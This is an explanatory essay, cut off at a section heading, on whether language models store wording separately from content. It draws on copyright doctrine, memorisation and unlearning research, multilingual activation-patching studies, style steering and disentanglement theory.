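# Separating expression from knowledge in the outputs of language models

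## The idea-expression distinction and its counterpart in language models

The idea-expression distinction is the rule that copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. A historian who publishes an account of a battle can stop others from reprinting her sentences, but anyone may read her book and describe the same battle in their own words.

People who build and constrain language models, the AI systems that generate text, face a version of the same distinction. One developer may want a model to stop reciting a novel but still be able to discuss it. Another may want to remove a dangerous laboratory procedure from a model altogether, so that no phrasing of a question can elicit it. Both assume that they can change what a model says without changing how it says it, or the reverse, which is far from obvious.

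### The rule in copyright law

American lawyers usually introduce the idea-expression distinction with *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 US Supreme Court case about book-keeping. In 1859 Charles Selden took steps to copyright a book that explained a new system of accounts, with an introductory essay and ruled blank forms. The forms' columns were arranged to show a whole day, week or month of business on one page or two facing pages. A man named Baker sold account books that used much the same system with different columns and headings, and after Selden's death the holder of his copyright sued. Justice Joseph Bradley found for Baker. Selden's copyright covered his explanation of the system but not the system itself, which anyone could use unless he had patented it. Bradley gave the example of a physician who publishes a treatise on a valuable medicinal mixture. The physician gains the exclusive right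 to print the treatise but gives the mixture to the public.

Bradley also recognized that the distinction would be hard to apply in some cases. Nobody could use Selden's system without ruling lines and headings much like Selden's, so Bradley treated these as "necessary incidents to the art" and as free to use as the art itself. He exempted ornamental designs and pictures from the argument because "their form is their essence" and they contain no separate art for others to use.

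Congress put the principle into statute in 1976. Section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* denies protection to any idea, procedure, system, concept or discovery, regardless of the form in which a work describes it. The House committee's report on the bill says that others may use the information a work reveals, and that the section left the existing distinction between idea and expression unchanged. Copyright doesn't protect facts either, and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as its example.

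Judges must still decide where an idea stops and its expression starts. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a film called *The Cohens and The Kellys* had taken too much from a play called *Abie's Irish Rose*. In both, the children of a Jewish father and an Irish father marry in secret and the fathers quarrel. Hand reasoned that protection must extend beyond the literal text, or a plagiarist could escape by changing a few words, but that beyond the text there is no natural place for it to end. Any play fits a series of increasingly general descriptions, ending with a bare statement of what the play is about, and at some point in the series the description becomes too general to own. "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can," Hand wrote. He accepted that any line would look arbitrary but held that courts must draw one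 anyway. For example, if *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a close enough copy of Malvolio might infringe, while a vain steward in love with his mistress would be only an idea.

The line is therefore one of degree, and two later doctrines show how much it depends on the subject. In *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios*, Judge Irving Kaufman (1980) considered Hoehling's book, which argued that a crewman had sabotaged the *Hindenburg* airship, and a film that used the same theory. Kaufman held that anyone could use the theory, whether or not Hoehling had thought of it first, because it was an interpretation of history. The works also shared a scene of the crew drinking in a German beer hall. No one can own such material, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*: incidents, characters or settings that are indispensable, or at least standard, in treating a given topic. Kaufman remarked that the distinction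 between an idea and its expression is "especially elusive" in fiction.

The other doctrine is merger, which leaves wording unprotected where an idea can take only one form or a few. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, in *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine*, read 150 judicial opinions on it. In one of them the detergent maker Procter & Gamble had used a sweepstakes rule almost word for word from another man's pamphlet. The court agreed that there was more than one way to write the rule, and still refused protection, since a few people copyrighting a handful of versions could have used up the subject. Courts have generally declined to say how many alternatives are enough, though one judge thought nine too few. Merger can also arrive late. A private body held full copyright in a model building code until two Texas towns enacted it, after which a federal appeals court held that anyone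 could post it as the law of those towns, because nobody can state a law accurately except in its own words. The text had not changed at all. (Samuelson herself resists reading *Baker* as a merger case. She takes it to be about explanations and systems, which is a narrower matter than expression and ideas in general.)

How much rewording is needed to avoid infringement depends on the kind of work. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) describes a spectrum from thin to thick protection. A news article made mostly of facts gets thin protection, which covers only verbatim or near-identical copying. A novel with developed characters gets thick protection, so even a thorough rewording may infringe if it keeps the distinctive characters and plot structure. Reproducing a work's plot, characters or other protected elements in different words is called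 non-literal copying.

The legal sense of "expression" therefore covers more than wording, and it varies from one work to the next. Engineers need a more fixed definition. For a language model, expression is the particular wording or manner of speaking in which something is said, and content is what is said, insofar as it could be said in other words. This distinction largely overlaps with the legal one, but it treats plots and characters as content, whereas the law may protect them as expression.

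### How a language model produces text, and repeats it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The computation passes through a stack of layers and uses a very large set of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions come closer to what actually follows in the training text. An activation is the vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes at a given layer and token position while it processes a text. Different texts produce different activations from the same weights. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training on selected examples, which adjusts the weights again.

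Training favours whatever makes the next token more probable, whether that is grammar, a fact about the world or an exact record of a page. Nothing in this procedure stores ideas separately from sentences.

Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to produce a long passage of its training text word for word, or nearly so. To test for it, researchers usually give the model the first *K* tokens of a passage from the training data, let it write the next *L*, and compare them with the original. The model usually takes the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several variants. A passage is discoverable if the model produces the rest when given the true opening from the training data, and extractable if someone without access to that data could construct a prompt that produces it. Approximate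 memorisation allows for small edits, up to a threshold. Another variant measures how likely the passage is to appear at least once when the model answers the same prompt many times. One of the studies the paper reviews found that randomised decoding nearly doubled the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about a model's weights, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A model can memorise text that no one is able to extract. Researchers still tend to measure memorisation through extraction, and by convention they count only matches of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words of English. Shorter matches can mislead because they may be stock phrases or come from the prompt. If a user types the first sentence of *Harry Potter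 and the Sorcerer's Stone* and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will do so whether or not it has memorised the book.

A model may reproduce text from its training data without having memorised it. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab gave Pythia 6.9B, a small open model, a fragment from a list of medical abbreviations. The model continued with a string of enzyme names that occurred exactly once in its training data, which looks like memorisation from a single exposure. But an earlier saved version of the model, not yet trained on that text, gave the same continuation. The model had evidently learned enough about enzymes and lists of abbreviations to produce the string without having been trained on it. The researchers therefore argue that measuring memorisation requires a counterfactual test of whether a model that was never trained on the passage would have produced it anyway. Training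 a new model for every passage is too expensive, so researchers approximate this test, for instance by holding out whole batches of text at once.

Unlearning aims to make a trained model match the same counterfactual, so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data or learned a certain subject. A method typically uses a forget set, the data it tries to erase, and a retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same. The result may be removal, which deletes the stored information, or only suppression, which stops the model from outputting information it still stores.

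### Four tasks

Developers meet the distinction in four kinds of work, and want something different from it in each.

| Task | What must go | What must stay | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The wording of protected works, and sometimes close copies of plot and character | Ideas and facts, and the ability to discuss the work | The model recites a page after a slightly altered prompt, or can no longer say what the book is about |
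| Hazardous knowledge | A dangerous subject, in every wording | Neighbouring harmless science | A rephrased or translated question still gets the answer, or ordinary biology answers get worse |
| Personal data | Facts tied to a particular person | Facts about other people, and general knowledge | A nickname or an indirect description brings the fact back, or the model loses facts about a namesake |
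| Persona | A manner of speaking | The factual claims, and their accuracy | A warmer model starts to agree with false statements |

Developers have opposite goals for copyright and hazardous knowledge. Copyright law allows a model to explain a chemistry textbook in new sentences, but a model that explains a nerve agent in new sentences still does the harm its developer was trying to prevent. With personal data, the developer needs to remove the link between a fact and a person, which can be worded in many ways. A street address, for example, is harmless in a list of buildings but private beside the name of the woman who lives there. A persona is the character a model presents, meaning its tone, traits and apparent point of view. When developers change a persona, they deliberately alter the model's manner and hope the facts stay the same.

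### A telephone number and an opening page

In a telephone number, wording and content coincide. Someone can write it with spaces, add a country code or spell the digits out as words, but no paraphrase can convey the number without its digits. A method that makes a model unable to produce the digits in any form therefore removes the content along with the wording.

*Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (O'Connor, 1991) concerned a rival's copying of listings from a Kansas telephone company's white pages. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the Court held that the names, towns and telephone numbers were not original to the company and so not protected. Originality and merger are separate grounds, but they can lead to the same result. Samuelson describes a parts dealer who copied a competitor's catalogue numbers; the court called their assignment "essentially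 random" and left them free for anyone to use. A telephone number therefore raises no copyright problem, but it may have to be removed as personal data.

The 50-token convention uses length as a stand-in for improbability. This works well for English prose, where short runs of words are easy to guess, but badly for random strings. The ten-digit number is well short of 50 tokens, yet a model guessing digits at random would produce it only about once in ten billion attempts. If the number was not in the prompt, a correct answer is strong evidence that the model stores it.

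*Harry Potter* opens with a sentence about Mr and Mrs Dursley of Privet Drive, who take pride in being normal. This paraphrase conveys that content without the author's wording. One can imagine a model that has lost the original sentence but can still say who the Dursleys are, where they live and what they are like, and another that recites the sentence when prompted but fails every question about it. In this case, wording and content are separable, at least as far as a test could detect. How much the law would let the first model say is a separate question, because the Dursleys are fictional characters and novels get strong protection.

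Most of what a model stores can be reworded more freely than a number but less freely than a page of prose. Recipes, chemical protocols and lines of computer code all allow some limited variation in wording, and courts argue over merger in cases like these.

### Three senses of "separable"

Two things are separable if one can change or remove either without changing the other. They are entangled if they depend on the same internal components, so that altering one alters the other. For a language model, "separable" can mean three things.

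Separability in outputs means that the model no longer recites the page but still answers questions about the plot. This behaviour does not show how the model does it. Separability in representations means that the part of the activations that carries the wording and the part that carries the content can be edited separately. Researchers test this by causal intervention, replacing or editing an activation and observing how the output changes. The Stanford researchers, for example, fed a model the Dursley sentence, replaced one activation with another from an unrelated prompt, and checked whether "thank you very much" still followed. Separability in weights, the most demanding of the three, means that someone can permanently change the stored numbers that produce the wording while leaving intact everything that produces the content.

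A system can stop outputting a text that its model still stores. A filter that blocks any answer matching a book, for example, leaves the model unchanged. Unlearning can also suppress text without removing it. The Stanford group applied three unlearning methods to 90 memorised passages of at least 50 tokens each. After unlearning, a model given the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet produced a saying about travel instead. Given a few more lines, it continued the original poem. Across the methods, altered prompts lengthened the recovered text by 10 to 15 tokens. The increase is modest and the models were small, but a model that can resume a text from the middle still stores it. Later training can also make stored text easier to extract. Xiong and colleagues cite work in which targeted fine-tuning made a model leak more of the sensitive data from its original training.

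Separable activations also do not guarantee separable weights. Suppose that one layer computes a number for phrasing, *p* = *wa*, and a number for content, *c* = *wb*, where *a* and *b* come from the text and *w* is a single shared weight. Someone who intervenes while the model runs can set *p* to zero without changing *c*, but removing the phrasing by setting *w* to zero removes the content too. Real models have many weights, and a later one may act on *p* alone, in which case editing that weight could permanently remove the phrasing and keep the content. Finding out whether a model has such a weight takes experiments. Activations can also mislead researchers about outputs. Part of an activation may track wording very well, yet editing it may show that later layers do not use it.

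Removing a passage from a model's weights also doesn't guarantee that the model won't output it. Pythia wrote its list of enzymes before it had ever seen that list, because general knowledge was enough to produce it. This hardly matters for a page of a novel, since a model is very unlikely to produce several hundred words of someone else's prose by chance. But it may matter a great deal for a dangerous procedure that follows from ordinary textbook chemistry.

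### The rival views

Researchers and lawyers disagree about which of these separations a language model permits. Some think that models store meaning separately from wording, so an edit could change either one alone. The Stanford group argues that models recite text using the same mechanisms that give them general language ability, so attempts to remove a memorised text will tend either to leave it in place or to damage the model. A more moderate view is that separation is a matter of degree, and that some material can be separated cleanly and some hardly at all. Others think that a finished model cannot be cleanly separated, and that developers must build the separation in during training. Haviv and colleagues, writing while courts still disagree about AI and copying, would judge the outputs, because proving that a model holds information about its training data does not show whether that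 information is expression.

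## The view that models store meaning separately from wording

The view that models store meaning separately from wording has a geometric version, which *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a paper on multilingual models, restates from earlier work. In this version, two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. Under a suitable measure of angle, such concepts correspond to activation directions at roughly right angles, so moving along one leaves the position along the other unchanged.

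The best evidence for the view comes from translation. "Small", "petit" and "小" have no letters in common, so a component that responds to all three must be responding to something other than spelling. A paraphrase within one language is weaker evidence because it usually keeps some of the original words, and a component that responds to both versions might only be responding to those words.

### One question in three languages

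*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It breaks the model's activations down into features, each of which responds to something a person can recognise, such as a request for an antonym, and traces how the features influence one another and the next word.

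The route was much the same in each language. Features for "antonym" and for small size led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the text's language. Near the output, the model combined the two and produced the word for "big" in that language. The overlap was large but far from complete. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the route, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to be kept in the researchers' simplified diagram for every prompt.

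The researchers then swapped each part of the computation in turn:

- To change the operation, they suppressed the antonym features and substituted synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used, although nothing French or Chinese had gone into the substitute.
- To change the word operated on, they replaced features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
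- To change the output language, they replaced the early features that detect the language of the text. The model answered the original question in the new language.

These swaps are causal interventions, and their results come close to what the view predicts. However, the answer changed only when the synonym features reached about four times their natural activation, and the researchers set them to six times. The threshold was similar across the languages, which suggests a common mechanism, but activations that strong may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. The Anthropic researchers also point out that a crucial link, from "antonym" to "large", works by redirecting the model's attention to earlier words, which their method can't detect.

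They also had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded which features each version activated. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, and the middle layers were much less so. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

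English still has a special role in this shared middle. The features for "say large" usually promote the English word more strongly than its equivalents in other languages, and the model needs extra language-specific features to produce those equivalents. The researchers describe English as the default output.

### Moving a concept between prompts

An earlier study by Wendler et al. (2024) suggested something similar. They used the logit lens, which reads a next-word prediction off an intermediate layer as though it were the last. On simple multilingual tasks, the intermediate predictions were in English before they were in the target language. The models may have worked in English and translated at the end, or they may have used a shared set of concepts that happened to be closest to English words. The logit lens only observes a model, so it could not show which representations the model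 used.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, therefore turned to activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. Each prompt gave five examples of single-word translations and then a sixth word for the model to translate. In their illustration, a source prompt asks for "book" to go from German into Italian, and a target prompt asks for "lemon" to go from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt into the same position in the target prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. The model's answer to the target prompt depended on the layer they chose:

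| Layer patched | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The model evidently determines the output language some layers before the concept. Patching in the middle layers changed the language but not the concept. To change the concept but not the language, the researchers patched at the word to be translated instead of at the end of the prompt, from a given layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote the Chinese word for "book".

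This could still happen without any shared concept. A model might hold a German version of "book" and have a separate mechanism for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues devised a test to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the activation for a word is the sum of a concept part, *z_C*, and a language part, *z_ℓ*. Averaging the activations for the same concept over *k* languages then gives

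(1/*k*) Σ (*z_C* + *z_ℓi*) = *z_C* + (1/*k*) Σ *z_ℓi*

Averaging a model's activations for the same concept across languages keeps the concept intact and blurs only the language parts. The model translated the average better than it translated an activation from a single prompt, while averaging over several prompts in the same two languages brought no such gain. If the concept and the language were entangled, the average would have been a mix of German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian versions, and the model should have translated it badly. The result held in other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. Models also wrote dictionary definitions of averaged concepts, and these were about as close to the reference definitions as those they wrote when given the word itself.

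A follow-up study makes the improvement look less impressive. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 26 versions of EuroLLM, a small model trained mainly on European languages, saved during training. Using 256 pairs of nouns, they averaged the activations for a concept such as "mill" over as many as 42 language pairs and patched the average into a prompt in different languages about another concept, such as "skirt". For most language pairs, from early in training, the model produced the patched concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally.

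Native speakers then reviewed the outputs and found that some of the apparent gains came from resolving ambiguity. The French *avocat* means both "attorney" and "avocado", and the unpatched model sometimes translated it as "avocado". An average over many languages keeps only the sense they share, so the patched model produced "attorney". Patching also stopped the model from copying *tour* unchanged into English instead of translating it as "tower". Körner and colleagues conclude that these are changes in behaviour rather than signs of better translation.

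That removes some of the support for the averaging argument, but not the main part. A model can write "mill" in French from an average that contains no French only if French output can draw on a representation that other languages share. But the gains were largest for output in English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. For the rarest words, patching made translation from French and Spanish into English worse. With enough data, a model seems to learn to represent concepts independently of their wording, though it does so unevenly.

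*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models formed a shared space in their middle layers regardless of how much of their training data was English. This is evidence that the shared space is not just a consequence of training on mostly English text.

### Steering along a direction of style

Translation keeps meaning fixed and changes nearly every word. Most of the tasks that developers face involve changes within one language, and for these researchers use steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024), by Kai Konen and colleagues, sets out a simple recipe. The researchers average a layer's activations over sentences in the target style, average them again over sentences in other styles, and subtract. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors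 for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) follows the same recipe and adds the resulting vectors at every layer. (Persona vectors, which shift a model's character traits, also come from contrasting activations.)

The recipe has an obvious flaw if the two groups of sentences differ in subject. If the joyful sentences are mostly about weddings and the others about traffic, the vector will contain some weddings. Paired texts avoid this, at least on the additive picture. If two texts share a content part *c* and have style parts *s₁* and *s₂*, then

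(*c* + *s₁*) − (*c* + *s₂*) = *s₁* − *s₂*

and the content cancels.

In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) built a steering vector from a sample of an author's writing. They had a model paraphrase the sample in the opposite manner on one aspect at a time, for example by replacing figurative language with literal language. They subtracted the activations for the paraphrase from those for the original and averaged over four paraphrases. They then merged the vectors for four aspects (figurative language, tone, perspective and structure) into a single vector *v*. While the model rewrites a new text, each activation *h* in a block of layers becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.

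To check whether each rewrite kept its source's meaning, they compared the two using SBERT, a model that scores the semantic similarity of two texts. With Qwen3-4B as the steered model, the average scores were 0.82 for Reddit posts, 0.75 for tweets and 0.86 for longer pieces. TinyStyler, a system trained for style transfer, scored 0.74, 0.75 and 0.70. One method that used only prompts scored higher on the longer pieces, at 0.93, but its rewrites were less like the target author's writing.

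These scores are reasonable evidence that the gist survives, but weaker evidence that the facts do. A similarity score doesn't check individual claims, so a rewrite could get a date wrong and still score well. A perfectly faithful rewrite may also score slightly lower just for using different words.

The additive picture also has a limit. If style and content lay at right angles throughout the activations, a stronger push along the style direction would change the style more without changing the content. Tran and colleagues found that the match with the author's style peaked at a strength of about 0.5, and that meaning preservation fell sharply beyond it. In one set of their tests on Reddit posts, an older method with a single style direction had a similarity score of 0.80 but barely changed the style (0.06 on their style measure). Their own merged vector raised the style score to 0.49, but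 similarity dropped to 0.69. Style and content may be partly entangled, or a large enough push in any direction may simply make a model write badly, since the strongest settings produced degenerate text.

Aspects of style are also hard to separate from one another. When researchers asked a model to change only vocabulary, a judge model rated vocabulary as the most changed aspect in 98.5% of cases. The figure was 93.5% for tone, 63.5% for perspective and only 25.5% for structure, because reorganising an argument tends to change its tone, syntax and word choice too. The order in which a writer makes her points is therefore harder to vary alone than her word choice, and it is also much closer to what a lawyer or a reader might call the substance of the work.

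### What paired examples can guarantee

Using pairs has some mathematical backing. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover content from enough pairs that have the same content but different style. They had images in mind, where the second of each pair is a cropped or recoloured copy of the first.

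Suppose that each observation *x* comes from content variables *c* and style variables *s* through a fixed process *f*, so that *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*). A second version has the same content and altered style: *x̃* = *f*(*c*, *s̃*). The learner never sees *c* or *s*. It trains an encoder *g*, which turns an observation into a list of numbers, to minimise

E‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̃*)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*))

The first term is the average squared difference between the encodings of the two versions. Style varies within a pair, so an encoder that depends on style makes this term larger. An encoder that gave every observation the same output would minimise the first term on its own. The second term prevents this by rewarding entropy, *H*, a measure of how spread out the outputs are, and the encoder does best by keeping all the content. According to the theorem, any smooth encoder that minimises the whole expression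 satisfies *g*(*x*) = *h*(*c*) for some invertible function *h*.

The encoding contains all of the content and nothing else. "Up to an invertible map" means that *h* may stretch or mix the content variables in any way that is reversible in principle. The theorem doesn't guarantee a separate number for each fact, which an engineer would need in order to delete just one.

The result allows style to depend on content, which is realistic, since people write about funerals differently from football. But it rests on several assumptions, and paraphrases break most of them:

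- The two versions have *exactly* the same content. Paraphrases often don't. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, told a model to preserve the content of headlines strictly, and it turned "racist fantasy fans" into "Fans of Racist Fantasy", which moves the racism from the people to the books.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing. If one model writes all the paraphrases, any habit that it never varies will look like content to the learner.
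- Content and style are continuous, and every combination of them can occur. Words are discrete, and a telephone number has hardly any alternative wordings.
- The process *f* is smooth and invertible, so each observation has only one possible content and style. Ambiguous sentences break this, as do ironic ones that a reader could also take literally.
- The learner knows how many content variables there are and has unlimited data. This is an idealisation for any kind of data, not a special problem with paraphrases.

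Von Kügelgen and colleagues think their results hold beyond continuous variables, but they didn't prove it. The first two assumptions matter more in practice, because the learner can identify content only as whatever the pairs leave unchanged. In their experiments, each image showed one of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot or a hare, under varying lights and backgrounds. When the researchers made pairs by taking small crops, the encoder kept the background colour almost perfectly but identified the object no better than chance. When they made pairs from the same images by also distorting the colours, it identified the object every time but lost the background colour.

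The theorem is also about a learner trained on matched pairs of observations, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token. It shows that separation is possible in principle but gives little reason to think that ordinary training achieves it. Translations in the training data may act as rough pairs. EuroLLM's developers introduced texts aligned across many languages in the last tenth of training, and word translation improved, particularly for languages with little data. They also greatly increased the share of high-quality text then, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

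### When the learned "style" is grammar

Wibisono and Wang tried this kind of separation on real text, and it mostly failed. They wanted to find out which features of a text influence readers, ignoring those a writer can't change. For example, a headline writer can make the headline of a tennis story more direct but can't make the story about an election. The researchers therefore had to split each text's embedding, a vector that summarises the text, into a content part and a style part.

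Their own theorem suits text better because it doesn't require smoothness or continuous variables. It uses pairs with the same style as well as pairs with the same content. The separation is complete if the content and style parts together reconstruct the original embedding perfectly and each part is identical across the pairs that share it. The proof assumes that content and style are statistically independent, and no real system meets these conditions perfectly.

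Wibisono and Wang collected 20,000 English headlines from general news sites. A Llama model wrote two variants of each: a paraphrase with the same content, and a headline about university life with the same grammatical structure. After training, the system could reconstruct headlines well, but when they combined the content of one headline with the style of another, the results were often garbled. For example, combining the content of a headline about West Australians boasting of their abundant lettuce with the style of one about Vietnam lifting Covid restrictions produced "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians." They concluded that the learned style was mostly grammatical structure.

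This happened because they had told the Llama model to preserve the grammatical skeleton. The failure therefore comes partly from the supervision, and it doesn't show that language models lack a separate representation of content. But it is evidence against the assumption that a good set of paraphrases is enough to extract one, since the learned content part should have kept the lettuce in the story and didn't.

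The same method worked on much simpler material, template sentences about food and drink. A classifier given the content part could tell whether a sentence was about food or drink with 100% accuracy, but whether it was positive or negative with only 53% accuracy. A classifier given the style part scored 52% on topic and 100% on sentiment. The researchers treated sentiment as style here but as content in their restaurant reviews, because turning a good review into a bad one changes what it says. Both choices are defensible, but someone using the method has to decide whether sentiment counts as style or content.

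Existing tools for measuring style can also capture content. Wibisono and Wang tested two published style embeddings, designed to ignore content, on the same kind of template sentences. A classifier could still use them to tell food from drink, with 97% and 96% accuracy.

### Concepts and passages

The evidence for shared concepts is good, at least for common ones, but it comes from experiments on single words, mostly nouns, in models that are small or, by late 2026, several generations old. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

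A larger gap between the translation and steering experiments and the problem of memorised text is that the prompt supplied the content. The model had to process "lemon" or a Reddit post in the prompt, and didn't have to retrieve a plot or a paragraph from its weights. Retrieval may work differently. For instance, whether a model recalls a fact about someone can depend on which of their names the prompt uses.

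A shared representation of pride or normality would help a model understand the opening sentence of *Harry Potter* in any language, but it would not specify the exact words or their order. A model that recites the sentence must store that information somewhere. It might be in the late, language-specific layers, far from the facts about the Dursleys, or the same weights might store both. To find out, researchers would have to disable the recitation and then ask the model about the family in English and in French. The experiments on languages and style also edited activations, not weights, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone can permanently delete a passage.

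## The view that recitation runs on the same machinery as general language ability

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) makes the main case that models recite text with the same components they use for all their other writing. The three Stanford researchers, who also produced the enzyme and sonnet examples, expect memorised text to be hardest to remove cleanly from the best models.

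Their 2024 study used Pythia, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The largest version they tested had 6.9 billion weights, and many of the experiments on internal components used a model with only 160 million. Later studies support parts of their account, but in some of them researchers suppressed recitation with less damage than the account would suggest.

### Two copies of one model

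Huang and colleagues took a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training, and trained two copies of it further on the same data. They inserted new passages at regular intervals for one copy, the treatment model. The other copy, the control model, was trained without these passages and so provides the counterfactual.

The 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, came from news, Wikipedia, scientific papers, novels and computer code published after Pythia's training data ended. The researchers checked that none shared more than 50 characters with the original data. They also made a version of each passage with its tokens randomly shuffled. To measure memorisation, they prompted the model with excerpts of various lengths and recorded the longest stretch it continued word for word.

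After a single exposure, the 6.9-billion-weight model could reproduce about 12 tokens (roughly nine words) of an ordinary passage and about five tokens of a shuffled one. In real training, the figure for ordinary passages is probably lower than 12, because models learn from texts in batches and memorisation fell as the batches grew. The largest batch tested held 128 texts, while Pythia's original training used 1,024.

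Some recited passages, like the enzyme list, seem to contradict this because they occur only once or twice in the training data. The researchers found that 54% of the rare passages the 6.9-billion-weight model recited followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. Another 21% had near-copies elsewhere in the data with different spacing, punctuation or wording. The rest were number sequences, repetitions and combinations of common patterns. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, also describes work in which models pieced together memorized passages from partly overlapping texts. Counting only exact copies can therefore badly understate how often a passage, or something close to it, appears in the training data.

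Better models memorised more. Later checkpoints retained longer stretches of text than earlier ones, and a model with 2.8 billion weights retained more after 20 exposures than the smallest model did after 40. This makes sense if a model stores only what it can't already predict, since a model that predicts English better has less to store per sentence.

Shuffled passages were usually harder to memorise than ordinary ones. If models looked up stored strings by their unusual token combinations, shuffling should have made memorisation easier, because it creates many such combinations. But later checkpoints also got better at memorising shuffled text, which they could hardly have reconstructed from grammar or meaning. Telephone numbers are also hard to reconstruct this way, so the case for shared machinery is weaker for personal data than for prose.

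### How much of a passage does the model store?

Huang and colleagues then used activation patching, one prompt token and one layer at a time, to test which parts of a prompt each recited token depends on.

Many recited tokens didn't depend on the prompt, and a smaller share did as the recitation went on. Instead, a token often depended on a nearby word through grammar, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one. In the Stanford AI Lab's example, the end of the Dursley sentence, "thank" depended on the name "Dursley", but "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", which the model had just written.

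"Thank you very much" is a stock phrase, so this is an easy case. The test also replaces only one activation at a time, so it could miss information stored in several places. And finding that a token depends only on the previous few words doesn't rule out memorisation, because the model may have learned that particular sequence from training on the passage.

The second intervention uses the control model to address part of this problem. The researchers examined 2,000 tokens from 120 passages recited by the smallest model. The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of them without having seen the passages. For the rest, the researchers copied activations from the treatment model into the control model to see whether it would produce the memorised token.

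Each layer has two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the activation at each token separately. The researchers could give the control model either the input to one of these parts or its finished output. If the input was enough, the control model's own weights could do the remaining work. They measured this with the ratio

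*R* = (*p*_in − *p*_none) / (*p*_out − *p*_none)

*p*_out is the success rate when they copied the part's output, *p*_in the rate when they copied only its input, and *p*_none the rate when they copied neither. If the three rates were 50%, 35% and 10%, the part would contribute 40 percentage points. The control model's own weights would account for 25 of them, so *R* would be about 63%.

*R* was above 50% in most layers. A few early components scored only about 30%, and the researchers think these probably store memorised information. Copying activations at the last layer produced the right next token 85% of the time. But no single layer's activations could make the control model recite four memorised tokens in a row, so the memory was evidently spread over many tokens.

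These results are partly expected, because the two copies had the same weights until shortly before the test and most of their components should therefore work alike. Still, the treatment model learned to recite the passages without building a new mechanism for it. In a further test, the researchers froze all the attention weights during the extra training. The model still memorised about 40 tokens per passage on average, or 80% of what it memorised when every weight could change, but only when the passages appeared often. This suggests that the feed-forward blocks can store new text while existing attention heads retrieve it.

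### Wording stored through content

Huang and colleagues infer that a model stores a passage as information about some of its tokens, held in abstract states that also represent meaning, rather than as a string of words. On their account, the model fills in the other tokens as it would in any other text. If they are right, wording is stored partly through content, and removing one could disturb the other.

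Tests with altered prompts give this view some support. The 6.9-billion-weight model still produced the memorised ending of the Dursley sentence when the prompt placed the family on Oak Street, or had "pleased to declare" in place of "proud to say". Substitutes with related meanings triggered the ending more often than random ones did. But prompts with nearly the same meaning could produce different endings. A prompt about "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive" produced the memorised ending, while one about the Weasleys "of number four, Privet Drive" produced a continuation in which they were expecting their first child.

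Recitation also depends heavily on the text before a passage. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models to fill gaps using the text on both sides. The models still relied mainly on the text before a gap, and the text after it wasn't enough to recover the exact wording. If they had memorized only the content, recall should have been easier from either side. They seem instead to have learned which wording follows which, though abstract states may link one stretch to the next.

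### Does shared machinery make removal harmful?

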